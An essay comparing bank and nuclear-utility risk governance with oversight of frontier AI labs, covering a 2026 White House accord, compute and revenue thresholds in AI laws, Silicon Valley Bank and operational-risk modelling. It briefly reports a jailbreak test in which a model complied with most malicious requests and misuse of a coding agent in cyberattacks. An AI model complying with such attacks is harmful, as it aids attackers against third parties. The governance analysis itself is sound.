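# Fitting bank and utility risk governance to fast-moving AI labs

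## What banks and utilities do about risk, and how an AI lab differs

Risk governance is the set of roles, committees and rules by which an organization decides which risks to take and who may stop an activity. Large banks and the electric utilities that run nuclear reactors have spent decades building it, partly from self-interest but largely because public authorities require it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are still working out theirs. In September 2026, six American technology companies promised the White House that they would adopt something close to the banks' version, and experts disagree about whether it will suit them.

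Most large banks follow the three lines model. The first line is the operating teams, which are responsible for the risks of their own work. The second is an independent risk and compliance function that challenges them. The third, internal audit, checks both and reports to the board of directors. The model's origins are obscure, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, described something similar in 1999, and Britain's Financial Services Authority was probably among the first to use the name, in 2003. The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators began to recommend it. Huibers surveyed 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries in 2015, and 75% reported that their organization followed it. Bantleon and colleagues surveyed chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2021 and found it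 at 96% of financial institutions. Both surveys covered only organizations with internal auditors, so the shares are probably lower among companies at large.

### One loan, three lines

Suppose a maker of packaging machinery asks a large bank for $40 million over five years. The banker who knows the company and the analyst who reviews its accounts are both in the first line. They propose an interest rate and grade the borrower, and their division takes the loss if the borrower fails. They must also stay within limits on lending to any one borrower or industry. Senior managers set these limits based on a board-approved statement of how much the bank is willing to lose and on what.

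The grade corresponds to a default rate. If borrowers with this grade have defaulted at a rate of 2% a year, and the bank has typically lost 40% of the balance when they did, the expected loss on a $40 million balance is 0.02 × 0.40 × $40 million, or $320,000 a year. The interest margin has to cover that loss. To estimate both percentages, the bank needs a loss history, its record of how earlier loans of this kind turned out.

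A credit officer in the second line now reads the file. She earns nothing extra if the loan closes, and she reports up to the chief risk officer, who does not report to the head of lending. She can refuse the loan, shrink it or demand collateral, and if the banker objects, both make their case to a credit committee. Elsewhere in the second line, specialists test the grading model, and compliance staff check the borrower against sanctions lists. In the United States, Federal Reserve rules require the largest bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which makes it harder for a chief executive to keep bad news from the board.

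Perhaps a year after the signing, internal auditors pull a sample of loan files and check whether the credit officer had the authority to approve the loan, whether anyone overrode the grade without giving a reason, and whether the borrower's quarterly reports arrived. They take no part in lending decisions, because they would then be auditing their own work. Their head reports to the board's audit committee. The directors will probably never hear of the packaging company, since they see totals, trends and breaches of limits.

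A bank can have all of this and still lose a lot of money. In early 2012, a unit of JPMorgan Chase built up a credit derivatives position that eventually cost the bank about $6.2 billion. A US Senate subcommittee later found that the unit had breached its risk limits more than 300 times in four months and had switched to a new model that roughly halved its reported risk. People in the second line saw the breaches but let the limits rise or the trading continue.

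### The same division of duties at a nuclear plant

A nuclear utility arranges similar duties around equipment. Each reactor needs backup diesel generators to power its cooling pumps if the grid fails. When one breaks down, the operators on shift, who are each personally licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), check the plant's technical specifications. These are part of the plant's operating license and state how long the reactor may run without that generator. The NRC's standard template allows 72 hours. If mechanics have not restored the generator by then, the operators must begin shutting the reactor down, regardless of the lost revenue. The utility settled this in advance, so the operators don't have to persuade the sales department.

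Several groups besides the shift crew also oversee safety. A committee of senior plant staff reviews changes to equipment and procedures that affect safety. A quality assurance department inspects the work of operators and engineers, and federal rules require it to be independent enough of cost and schedule pressures to put safety first. Most utilities also bring in a review board with outside experts, and many have a committee of directors that deals only with nuclear matters. A utility's lines of defense have different names from a bank's and overlap more, but in both cases people other than those who profit from running the activity can also halt it.

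Banks estimate the risk of default by counting past defaults. Reactor accidents have been too rare for that, so nuclear engineers estimate the chance of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which break often enough to leave a record.

### The authority outside

Independence within a firm is fragile when the same chief executive pays everyone. In both banking and utilities, that independence is strengthened by a supervisor, a public authority that licenses a firm, inspects it and can restrict its business.

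Federal supervisors have long assigned teams of examiners to the largest American banks year-round, many of them working in the banks' offices. The examiners read credit officers' memos and auditors' findings, and if management has ignored a finding, the government takes it up with the bank. Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that shareholders take losses before depositors do. Under the Basel Committee's standard method, a loan to a company without a credit rating counts at full value, so the bank needs capital equal to at least 8% of it. A further buffer raises the figure to 10.5%, or $4.2 million on a $40 million loan. Supervisors can also stop a bank from growing. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from expanding beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it repaired its governance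 and risk management after a series of consumer abuses. The Fed lifted the cap only in June 2025.

The NRC usually stations two or more resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, with access to the control room and logs. In March 1987 the agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed off for about two years.

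American nuclear utilities also police one another. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced engineers to evaluate member plants. In his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited it with real improvements but found that it relied on the NRC, because utilities knew the regulator might step in if they ignored their peers. The institute, with that regulator behind it, is probably the closest precedent for what the AI companies have now agreed to do.

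### How an AI lab differs

In a bank, lending is one job and research into better credit models is another. A frontier developer mixes them. The researchers who train a model are often the people who know best what it can do, and the model they are studying is also the next product. It may be at work inside the company, writing code, long before any customer sees it. The risk does not wait for a signature either. A loan can hurt the bank only after the money goes out, whereas a model under training or test may already have tools and a network connection. In its review of the events of autumn 2026, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists "recent agent-enabled cyber breaches" among the reasons for rising concern. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools.)

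The leading AI labs take in several times as much revenue per employee as JPMorgan Chase. The bank had about 317,000 employees at the end of 2024 and revenue of roughly $178 billion that year, or some $560,000 per employee. The labs could easily pay for a second line of defense, but they have fewer people to spare who understand the models well enough to challenge the teams that built them.

AI labs also replace their products faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced five models between June 9 and September 28, 2026 (Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), or about one every four weeks. At that rate, an internal auditor who pulled the file a year after signing, as with the loan, would be examining a model that the company had replaced several times.

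AI labs also differ from banks in who bears the harm. When a loan goes bad, the bank loses money first, so its managers have at least a selfish reason to listen to the credit officer. The gravest harms people fear from AI, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, would fall mostly on people outside the lab. There is no loss history from which to price such harms, and no capital rule that would make the lab's owners pay first.

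Most AI labs have internal safety teams, and several have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. However, outside raters such as SaferAI gave the labs' risk management poor marks in 2025. Up to the end of 2026, no US authority licensed the training of models or could order a company to stop.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI that same day. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

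The accord first states that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The first is internal controls that will monitor what each company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in both training and deployment. These controls will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team will make sure that the controls work and that problems are fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing. Fourth, an independent board committee will receive reports from the other three layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set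 standards and best practices.

Anyone who has worked in a bank will recognize the drawing. The table sets it beside the two older arrangements.

| Role | Large bank | Nuclear utility | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the activity and its controls | Lending and trading desks | Licensed operators and maintenance crews | Staff who monitor models in training and deployment |
| Can refuse a particular risk | Credit officers, chief risk officer | Shift crew under the technical specifications, review committees | None in the text |
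| Checks that controls work | Risk department and internal audit | Quality assurance | An internal team |
| Outside check without public authority | External auditor | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | External auditor or evaluator |
| Board body | Risk committee and audit committee | Nuclear committee, at many utilities | One independent committee |
| Supervisor | Federal Reserve and other agencies | NRC | None |

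The empty cell in the last row has drawn most of the comment. Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The gap in the second row deserves as much attention. The internal team and the external auditor must both check whether controls are "operating as intended", but the Accord gives nobody the credit officer's job of asking whether to take the risk at all. A company whose monitoring worked as designed could pass every check while training a model that a competent second line would have refused. The text also doesn't require the internal team to be independent of the people whose controls it tests, though a company is free to arrange that.

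The Accord has essentially no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and the official phrase is "morally binding". On legislation, the signatories said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the document provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so the six companies may each hire a different auditor, and those auditors may measure different things. There may still be one limited way to enforce the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it might have a case against a signatory that publicly promised an independent audit and never held one. No one has tried this with the Accord.

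On October 4 the president announced a Super Intelligence Force under four senior officials, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. The task force coordinates policy and cannot grant or withdraw licenses.

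Its first visible result came on December 3, when officials met the signatories and published dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce how they would put their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The order is odd, because an auditor could be under contract for a month with no minimum standard to audit against. But three months from signature to a named auditor is quick for corporate governance, and outsiders can check whether the companies meet the dates.

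Congress and the states may yet fill in the last row. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover much of the same ground as the Accord, including internal risk management and third-party evaluation. The firm also reports that Illinois already requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. It warns that the companies' plan to set standards together may raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow, or "pace", AI development.

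### Five claims against the transfer

The Accord assumes that AI labs resemble banks, a comparison others had argued for earlier and in more detail. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, described how an AI company could fill each of the three lines, with research leads and product managers in the first. He expected the three lines model to "identify and close gaps in risk coverage" and to help the board oversee management. In 2024 Ben Robinson and James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged frontier developers to adopt established practice from other safety-critical industries, with the three lines at its center. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model as a whole reduces risk and found none, only some favorable results for internal audit. He added that even good evidence from banks might not apply to companies built around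 research.

Few critics reject the whole idea. Their objections rest on five separate claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

1. The structures are too slow. Maria Zhivitskaya, who studied the three lines model in banks, recorded the complaint that each added layer costs efficiency. Software engineers put it more sharply. In *Accelerate* (2018) Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim found that teams which needed sign-off from an outside body released more slowly and had no fewer failures, and they recommended review by peers and automated checks. A company that ships a model every four weeks would feel the delay far more than a lender does.

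2. They need loss data. The expected-loss sum for the packaging company works because the bank has seen thousands of similar borrowers. Leonie Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk from frontier AI are still too unreliable to settle decisions by themselves, and advised companies to lean mainly on capability thresholds. Here a leading advocate of the three lines is also a source of the objection. Nuclear engineers would answer that a missing accident record never kept them from setting limits, although they at least knew how often their valves failed.

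3. They cost too much. This complaint too comes from banking, where critics call the model bureaucratic. It has most force for a start-up with forty employees and least for the companies that signed the Accord. For the latter the scarce thing is expertise, and Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, named exactly this as a weakness of the second line in banks: its staff often lack the skill to challenge the people who take the risks.

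4. They do not suit mission-driven legal forms. A bank's risk officers report to directors whom shareholders elect. Several AI labs have other arrangements, such as a controlling nonprofit or, at Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, a trust with the power to choose directors. Few people argue this claim outright. Founders and their lawyers make it in practice when they design a body of their own to guard the mission, on the reasoning that AI's effects reach far beyond the company's shareholders. One can also turn the claim around, since a board with a public mission has even more need of someone who will tell it the truth about risk.

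5. They become a show. Howard Davies, the first chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, and Zhivitskaya wrote in 2018 that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and they called the model's effectiveness untested. Arndorfer and Minto's remedy was to count supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line, working closely with internal audit. The Accord's signatories have taken on the auditor without the supervisor, and nothing in the text defines how independent that auditor must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this sort of gap a "giant loophole". She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may perform them.

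## Deciding which organizations are large or risky enough

The White House Accord covers six companies because six executives signed it. Reaching the rest of the industry requires a rule for which companies to include, and a founder deciding when to hire a first risk officer needs one too. The usual guide is proportionality, the principle that requirements should rise with a firm's size, complexity or danger. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and other American industries, describes it as fitting requirements to a firm's level of risk and its capacity to comply. In banking, both usually increase with size, since a large bank can lose more of other people's money and has more staff to handle compliance. But an AI lab with forty employees and a dangerous model has a high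 level of risk and little capacity to comply.

### Four yardsticks

Bank regulators mostly count assets. This is a reasonable proxy for banks because their assets are chiefly loans and securities, which are the things that go bad. It works poorly for AI labs because American accounting rules generally require companies to write off research spending immediately, so a trained model hardly appears on a lab's balance sheet. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* reports that Anthropic had about $147.4 billion in total assets on June 30, 2026, including $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That total mostly reflects how much investors have put in. An asset test would still pick out a lab that has raised billions and sold nothing.

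A revenue test could identify a dangerous lab too late, because a lab may use a model internally long before selling it. Safe Superintelligence, for example, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product on sale. Revenue is still easy to audit, and it helps a regulator see which labs can afford a risk department.

Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so it is the only one of the four that lets a regulator act before a particular model exists. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended compute thresholds as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, but warned against using them alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker argued the same year that the link between compute and risk is too loose and changeable to rely on heavily. The Chinese lab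 DeepSeek soon provided a good example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute, estimated that training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold that California later adopted. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on top of V3, and R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model of the time on mathematics and coding tests. A later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it with a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

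A fixed compute threshold also covers too many models over time. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and many will be ordinary by then.

Capability is the criterion closest to what people fear, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. But capability has to be tested, and testers miss abilities they did not think to look for. Developers mostly evaluate their own models, and a small lab needs evaluation staff to find out whether its models are capable enough to require such staff.

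### How the bank lines moved

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, set two asset thresholds. Publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to form a risk committee of the board. Bank holding companies with at least $50 billion had to meet "enhanced prudential standards", which include stress tests, liquidity rules and stricter risk management. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for risk committees to $50 billion and the threshold for automatically applying the enhanced standards to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could choose which of the standards to apply to companies between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 it chose a lighter set for most of them.

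The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and examines national banks, applies its 2014 heightened standards to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion. These standards are probably the closest American rules come to making the three lines model law. They call for a written framework that assigns duties to each line, and for a board that includes at least two independent directors and approves the bank's statement of risk appetite.

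In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards to $700 billion. Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026) reports that this would cut the number of banks under the standards from 38 to eight. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* counts organizations instead of banks and reports a drop from 31 to five.

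The OCC (2025) justified the change by citing the "extreme prescriptiveness" of its own guidelines, which specify, for example, when risk managers should take a problem to the chief executive and what an internal audit report should contain. It argued that smaller banks would do better designing their own frameworks. It first considered a threshold of $500 billion, then moved to $700 billion to match a capital rule it had just adopted with two other agencies. It therefore chose the number more for consistency between rules than because of any finding about which banks' risk departments fail. The agency kept the power to apply the standards to a smaller bank whose operations are highly complex, though it expects to use that power only in "extraordinary circumstances". Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* points out that the Fed's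 enhanced standards may still apply from $100 billion, which would include a bank with $300 billion in assets.

The proposal was slow to become a rule. In a July speech, *One Year Accomplishments*, Comptroller Gould (2026) still listed the higher threshold as a proposal. According to Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026), in November he named capital, money laundering and community reinvestment as his priorities for the short to medium term, but not the heightened standards.

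A related threshold has changed faster. In late 2024 the OCC lowered the asset cutoff for its recovery planning guidelines, under which banks plan how to survive severe stress, from $250 billion to $100 billion. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026) reported that the agency rescinded the guidelines on March 31, 2026. A bank with $150 billion in assets could gain and lose the duty in about a year and a half without any change in its own risk. An AI lab that builds a second line of defense only because a statute requires it should expect similar swings in the requirement.

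### Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its category

The Federal Reserve published its review of Silicon Valley Bank on April 28, 2023, seven weeks after the bank failed. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review. The bank's clients were mostly technology start-ups, which deposited the money they raised from venture capitalists. Its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion two years later.

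Under the Fed's rules, a company changed category when its average assets over four quarters passed a threshold. Silicon Valley Bank's parent passed $100 billion and moved to the Fed's group of large banks in February 2021. A new team of examiners took over, and the heavier requirements took effect in stages. The company's first supervisory stress test was due in 2024, about three years after it crossed the threshold.

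Silicon Valley Bank did not have those three years. In May 2022 examiners found serious weaknesses in its board oversight, risk management program and internal audit, which make up most of the structure described in the previous section. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year. Examiners issued their first ratings under the large-bank system only in August 2022. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning they had asked for about $100 billion more. Regulators closed the bank that morning. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, roughly three times as many as its peers.

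Barr's review partly blamed the higher thresholds of 2018 and 2019. It estimated that under the earlier rules, the company would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Greg Becker, the bank's chief executive, had urged the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold. But the thresholds don't explain everything. The Fed's stress scenarios for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, and the bank lost money because rates rose, so it might well have passed an earlier test. Examiners had also found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

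Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic, which all failed in spring 2023, had between about $110 billion and $213 billion each in assets at the end of 2022. None was a national bank, so the risk governance standards of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) did not apply to them. A national bank of the same size would also fall outside the standards if the OCC adopts its proposed $700 billion threshold.

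Regulators have also used judgment instead of a numerical threshold. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* describes an August 2026 rule under which examiners weigh a bank's size, complexity and activities, and may intervene over smaller problems as its risks increase. The agencies declined to quantify "likely" or "material" harm. That flexibility would suit AI, but the rule's definition of harm would be too narrow. To call a practice unsafe or unsound, examiners must link it to the bank's own financial condition or to the deposit insurance fund. An AI lab might suffer no financial harm if someone used its model to help attack a hospital.

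### The lines in AI law

California was the first state to write size and compute thresholds into a law on frontier AI. Its SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small lab inside a giant company counts as large. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Only large ones must publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face the act's fines of up to $1 million per violation.

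The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It also covered some models that developers had made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Amendments in 2026 replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, which California's act does not, so whether a company is covered matters more in Illinois.

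| Rule | Compute line | Revenue line | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over $500 million the previous year, for the heavier duties | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over $500 million the previous year | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as a presumption | None | August 2, 2025; Commission can fine from August 2026 |

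The European Union sets its compute threshold ten times lower and presumes that models above it pose systemic risk. A developer may contest that presumption, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold on grounds such as its abilities or number of users. That power is the closest equivalent in AI law to the OCC's authority over small but complex banks. Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, small firms may use simplified methods and ask the Commission's AI Office for help with outside evaluations. These allowances extend to firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited finances. But a firm needs to stay within only one of the two financial ceilings, on turnover or on total assets, so an independent lab with fifty employees, no sales and a billion euros in the bank could count as small.

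### Anthropic's uncovered year

We can test the revenue threshold on a real company using the figures in Anthropic's prospectus. Financial Express gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, and CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* reports the same figures after rounding. If a law like California's had been in force throughout, Anthropic would have been below the $500 million threshold in both 2024 and 2025, because the regulator would have looked at the previous year's revenue. It would have become a large developer on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 actually took effect, with about nine times the required revenue.

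By then Anthropic had released the Claude 3 models (March 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a first version of its coding agent (February 2025), Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It released Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. So the company's own capability threshold took effect more than seven months before the revenue test would have. Anthropic also disclosed that in September 2025 a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few.

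This deserves limited weight for two reasons. Anthropic has not published the compute behind most of its models, so some may have been trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations anyway. It had also followed a published safety policy since 2023, so the law would have changed less there than at a company with no policy.

A quarterly check of revenue over the previous twelve months could have shortened the gap. Anthropic would have qualified by June 30, 2025, at the latest, since it took in $1,163 million in the first half of that year alone. New York's original spending test would probably have covered Anthropic even sooner. CNA reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses far exceeded its revenue over the past three years, which implies that it spent well above $386 million on compute in 2024, though the test counted only spending on training frontier models. Labs spend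 before they earn, so spending is the earlier signal, and it's a pity that New York dropped the test.

AI labs can also grow far faster than the banks the Fed supervised. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, while Anthropic's revenue grew nearly twelvefold in one.

### Small and dangerous, large and harmless

Imagine a lab with forty employees, $20 million in revenue and wealthy backers, which trains a general model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In California it is a frontier developer, so it must publish basic information and report incidents. But it doesn't have to write a safety framework, and it faces no fine under the act if it fails to report. If the lab keeps its model for internal research and sells nothing, these lighter requirements can apply indefinitely.

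Now suppose the same forty people train a specialized biology model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fiftieth of California's threshold and a fifth of Europe's. No American threshold applies. In Europe, the Commission might designate the model if it counts as general-purpose and someone there knows what it can do. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, trained a model of about this size, Evo 2, on DNA from across the tree of life and released it in 2025. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants because they worried about misuse, though no threshold required them to.

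Newsom made this objection in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, keeps the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold. The bills differ mostly in the duties they impose. SB 1047's were much heavier and included being able to shut a model down. A narrow scope is easier to defend when the duties are light.

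The opposite mistake, covering a company whose models cannot pose catastrophic risks, is less worrying. A carmaker with $100 billion in revenue might train a general assistant for its dashboards with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would count as a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, even though its assistant would be weaker than models anyone can download. The work would waste a few employees' time, a small burden for a company that size. The act would not cover a retailer that trains only a recommendation system, because it applies only to foundation models, which developers design for a broad range of tasks. Missing a dangerous lab does far more harm than covering a carmaker unnecessarily, so a lawmaker should probably accept covering many carmakers to catch one forty-person lab.

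Heim and Koessler's advice suggests using compute, with a fairly low threshold, to decide who must run tests, and using the test results to decide who needs a full second line of defense. Revenue could then set the size of fines and the amount of paperwork. Specialized biology models would still need their own threshold, perhaps based on training data. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions.

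### What uniform rules cost small firms

The case for sparing small firms rests largely on studies of banks. Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in 2016 that, in a national survey of community banks, compliance made up 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets and 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. In 2013, Ron Feldman, Ken Heinecke and Jason Schmidt of the Minneapolis Fed estimated that if new rules forced each bank to hire two more people, about a third of banks with less than $50 million in assets would become unprofitable.

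Regulators now cite this burden themselves. In a separate notice, the OCC (2025) wrote of the "negative impact that one-size-fits-all supervision has had" on community banks. According to Newsroom America, Gould said that almost half of community banks have closed since the financial crisis. But many of those banks merged, and low interest rates and technology costs also hurt community banks, so we can't tell from the closures how much regulation contributed.

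The survey figures also come from bankers, who have a reason to overstate their costs. Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao tried to avoid this problem by studying banks' behavior. If crossing a threshold is expensive, banks should cluster just below it, and researchers can estimate the cost from the size of the cluster. They found such clustering below the Dodd-Frank thresholds. The cost it implied was substantial, but significantly lower than banks' own estimates. The pattern is different across the whole American economy. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated in 2023 that the average firm spends between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, and that the share rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, then falls. The smallest firms spend a smaller share, probably because many rules exempt them.

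The one lesson for AI labs that the bank studies support fairly well is that compliance has a fixed cost. Testing whether a model helps with bioweapons costs a small lab about as much as a large one. Three risk staff would make up 7.5% of a forty-person lab but about 0.06% of Anthropic, which had some 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi.

A firm with few employees can cause as large a catastrophe as one with many. A bank with $50 million in assets can lose at most about $50 million, and deposit insurance covers most of what its customers would lose. The harm from a small lab's model has no similar limit. A lab with few employees may also have plenty of money. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, and at the same efficiency a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost around $160 million. Newer chips lower that figure, but a lab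 that can pay anything close to it can also pay three risk staff. The objection that risk governance costs too much is much stronger for the biology lab, whose model might cost a few million dollars to train. For that lab, the EU's offer of help with outside evaluations seems better than an exemption, because it lowers the lab's costs and the model still gets tested.

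## Sorting risks with a loss record from risks without one

Once a lab has risk staff, however many, they must work out which of its risks they can quantify. Banks routinely quantify the risk on loans. They also tried to quantify the risk of their own mishaps, such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures, until regulators lost patience with the results. That attempt is a good guide to how much data a lab would need before it could treat a risk the way a bank treats a loan.

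### How banks modelled their own mishaps

Bankers call these mishaps operational risk. Basel II, the capital rules the Basel Committee published in 2004, required banks to hold capital against them and let a bank calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor approved. The bank needed enough capital to cover annual losses up to the 99.9th percentile, a level that losses would exceed in only one year in a thousand.

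A popular method was the loss distribution approach. As *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) explains, a bank first sorted its past losses into a grid of about eight business lines and seven event types. For each cell, analysts fitted one curve to the number of losses in a year and another to the size of a single loss. A computer could then simulate a year by drawing a number of losses from the first curve and a size for each from the second, and adding up the sizes. After perhaps a million simulated years, the analysts read off the total that only one year in a thousand exceeded. For their own planning, banks typically used a total that only three years in ten thousand exceeded (the 99.97% point), according to *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014).

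A shortcut makes it easier to see how much data this takes. The biggest operational losses are so much larger than ordinary ones that a terrible year is nearly always a year with one terrible loss. In January 2008, for example, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing out the unauthorized positions of a single trader. So if a bank suffers *λ* losses a year on average, the chance that the year's total exceeds some large amount *x* is roughly *λ* times the chance that any one loss exceeds it:

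*P*(year's total > *x*) ≈ *λ* × *P*(one loss > *x*)

Suppose the bank has two losses a year. The left side must equal 1 in 1,000, so the chance on the right must be 1 in 2,000. The bank therefore needs to know the size of a loss that only one loss in 2,000 exceeds. Basel II asked for five years of internal data, which at two losses a year is about ten losses. The bank would need a thousand years to collect 2,000. (This single-loss approximation holds for heavy-tailed losses, and its accuracy varies with the shape of the curves, as *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) points out.)

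Suppose the ten losses have a median of $100,000, and the analysts assume that the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is 2, the 1-in-2,000 loss is about $72 million. But with only ten observations, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.45. One standard error lower, at 1.55, the loss is $16 million, and one standard error higher, at 2.45, it is $317 million. Two competent analysts could defend figures nearly twenty times apart, and shareholders would have to fund the difference.

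Ten losses were too few, so Basel II required banks to supplement their own records with outside loss data and scenario analysis, in which managers imagine rare disasters and estimate their cost, as *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) describes. Many banks pooled their records through ORX, an industry association. This gave analysts more data, but they then had to judge how relevant another bank's rogue-trading loss was to their own bank.

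In March 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) proposed abolishing the internal models. It called the modelling "unduly complex" and said it had produced excessive differences in measured risk between banks and too little capital at some of them. Its consultation paper, *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), said the variation had "eroded confidence" in banks' capital ratios. Some specialists wanted to keep the models and standardize how banks built them, but the Committee went ahead. According to ORX, its final standard of December 2017 bases capital mainly on a bank's income, with an adjustment for past losses that each country may leave out. The European Union and Britain left it out, so European banks with decades of loss records now calculate this capital without using them.

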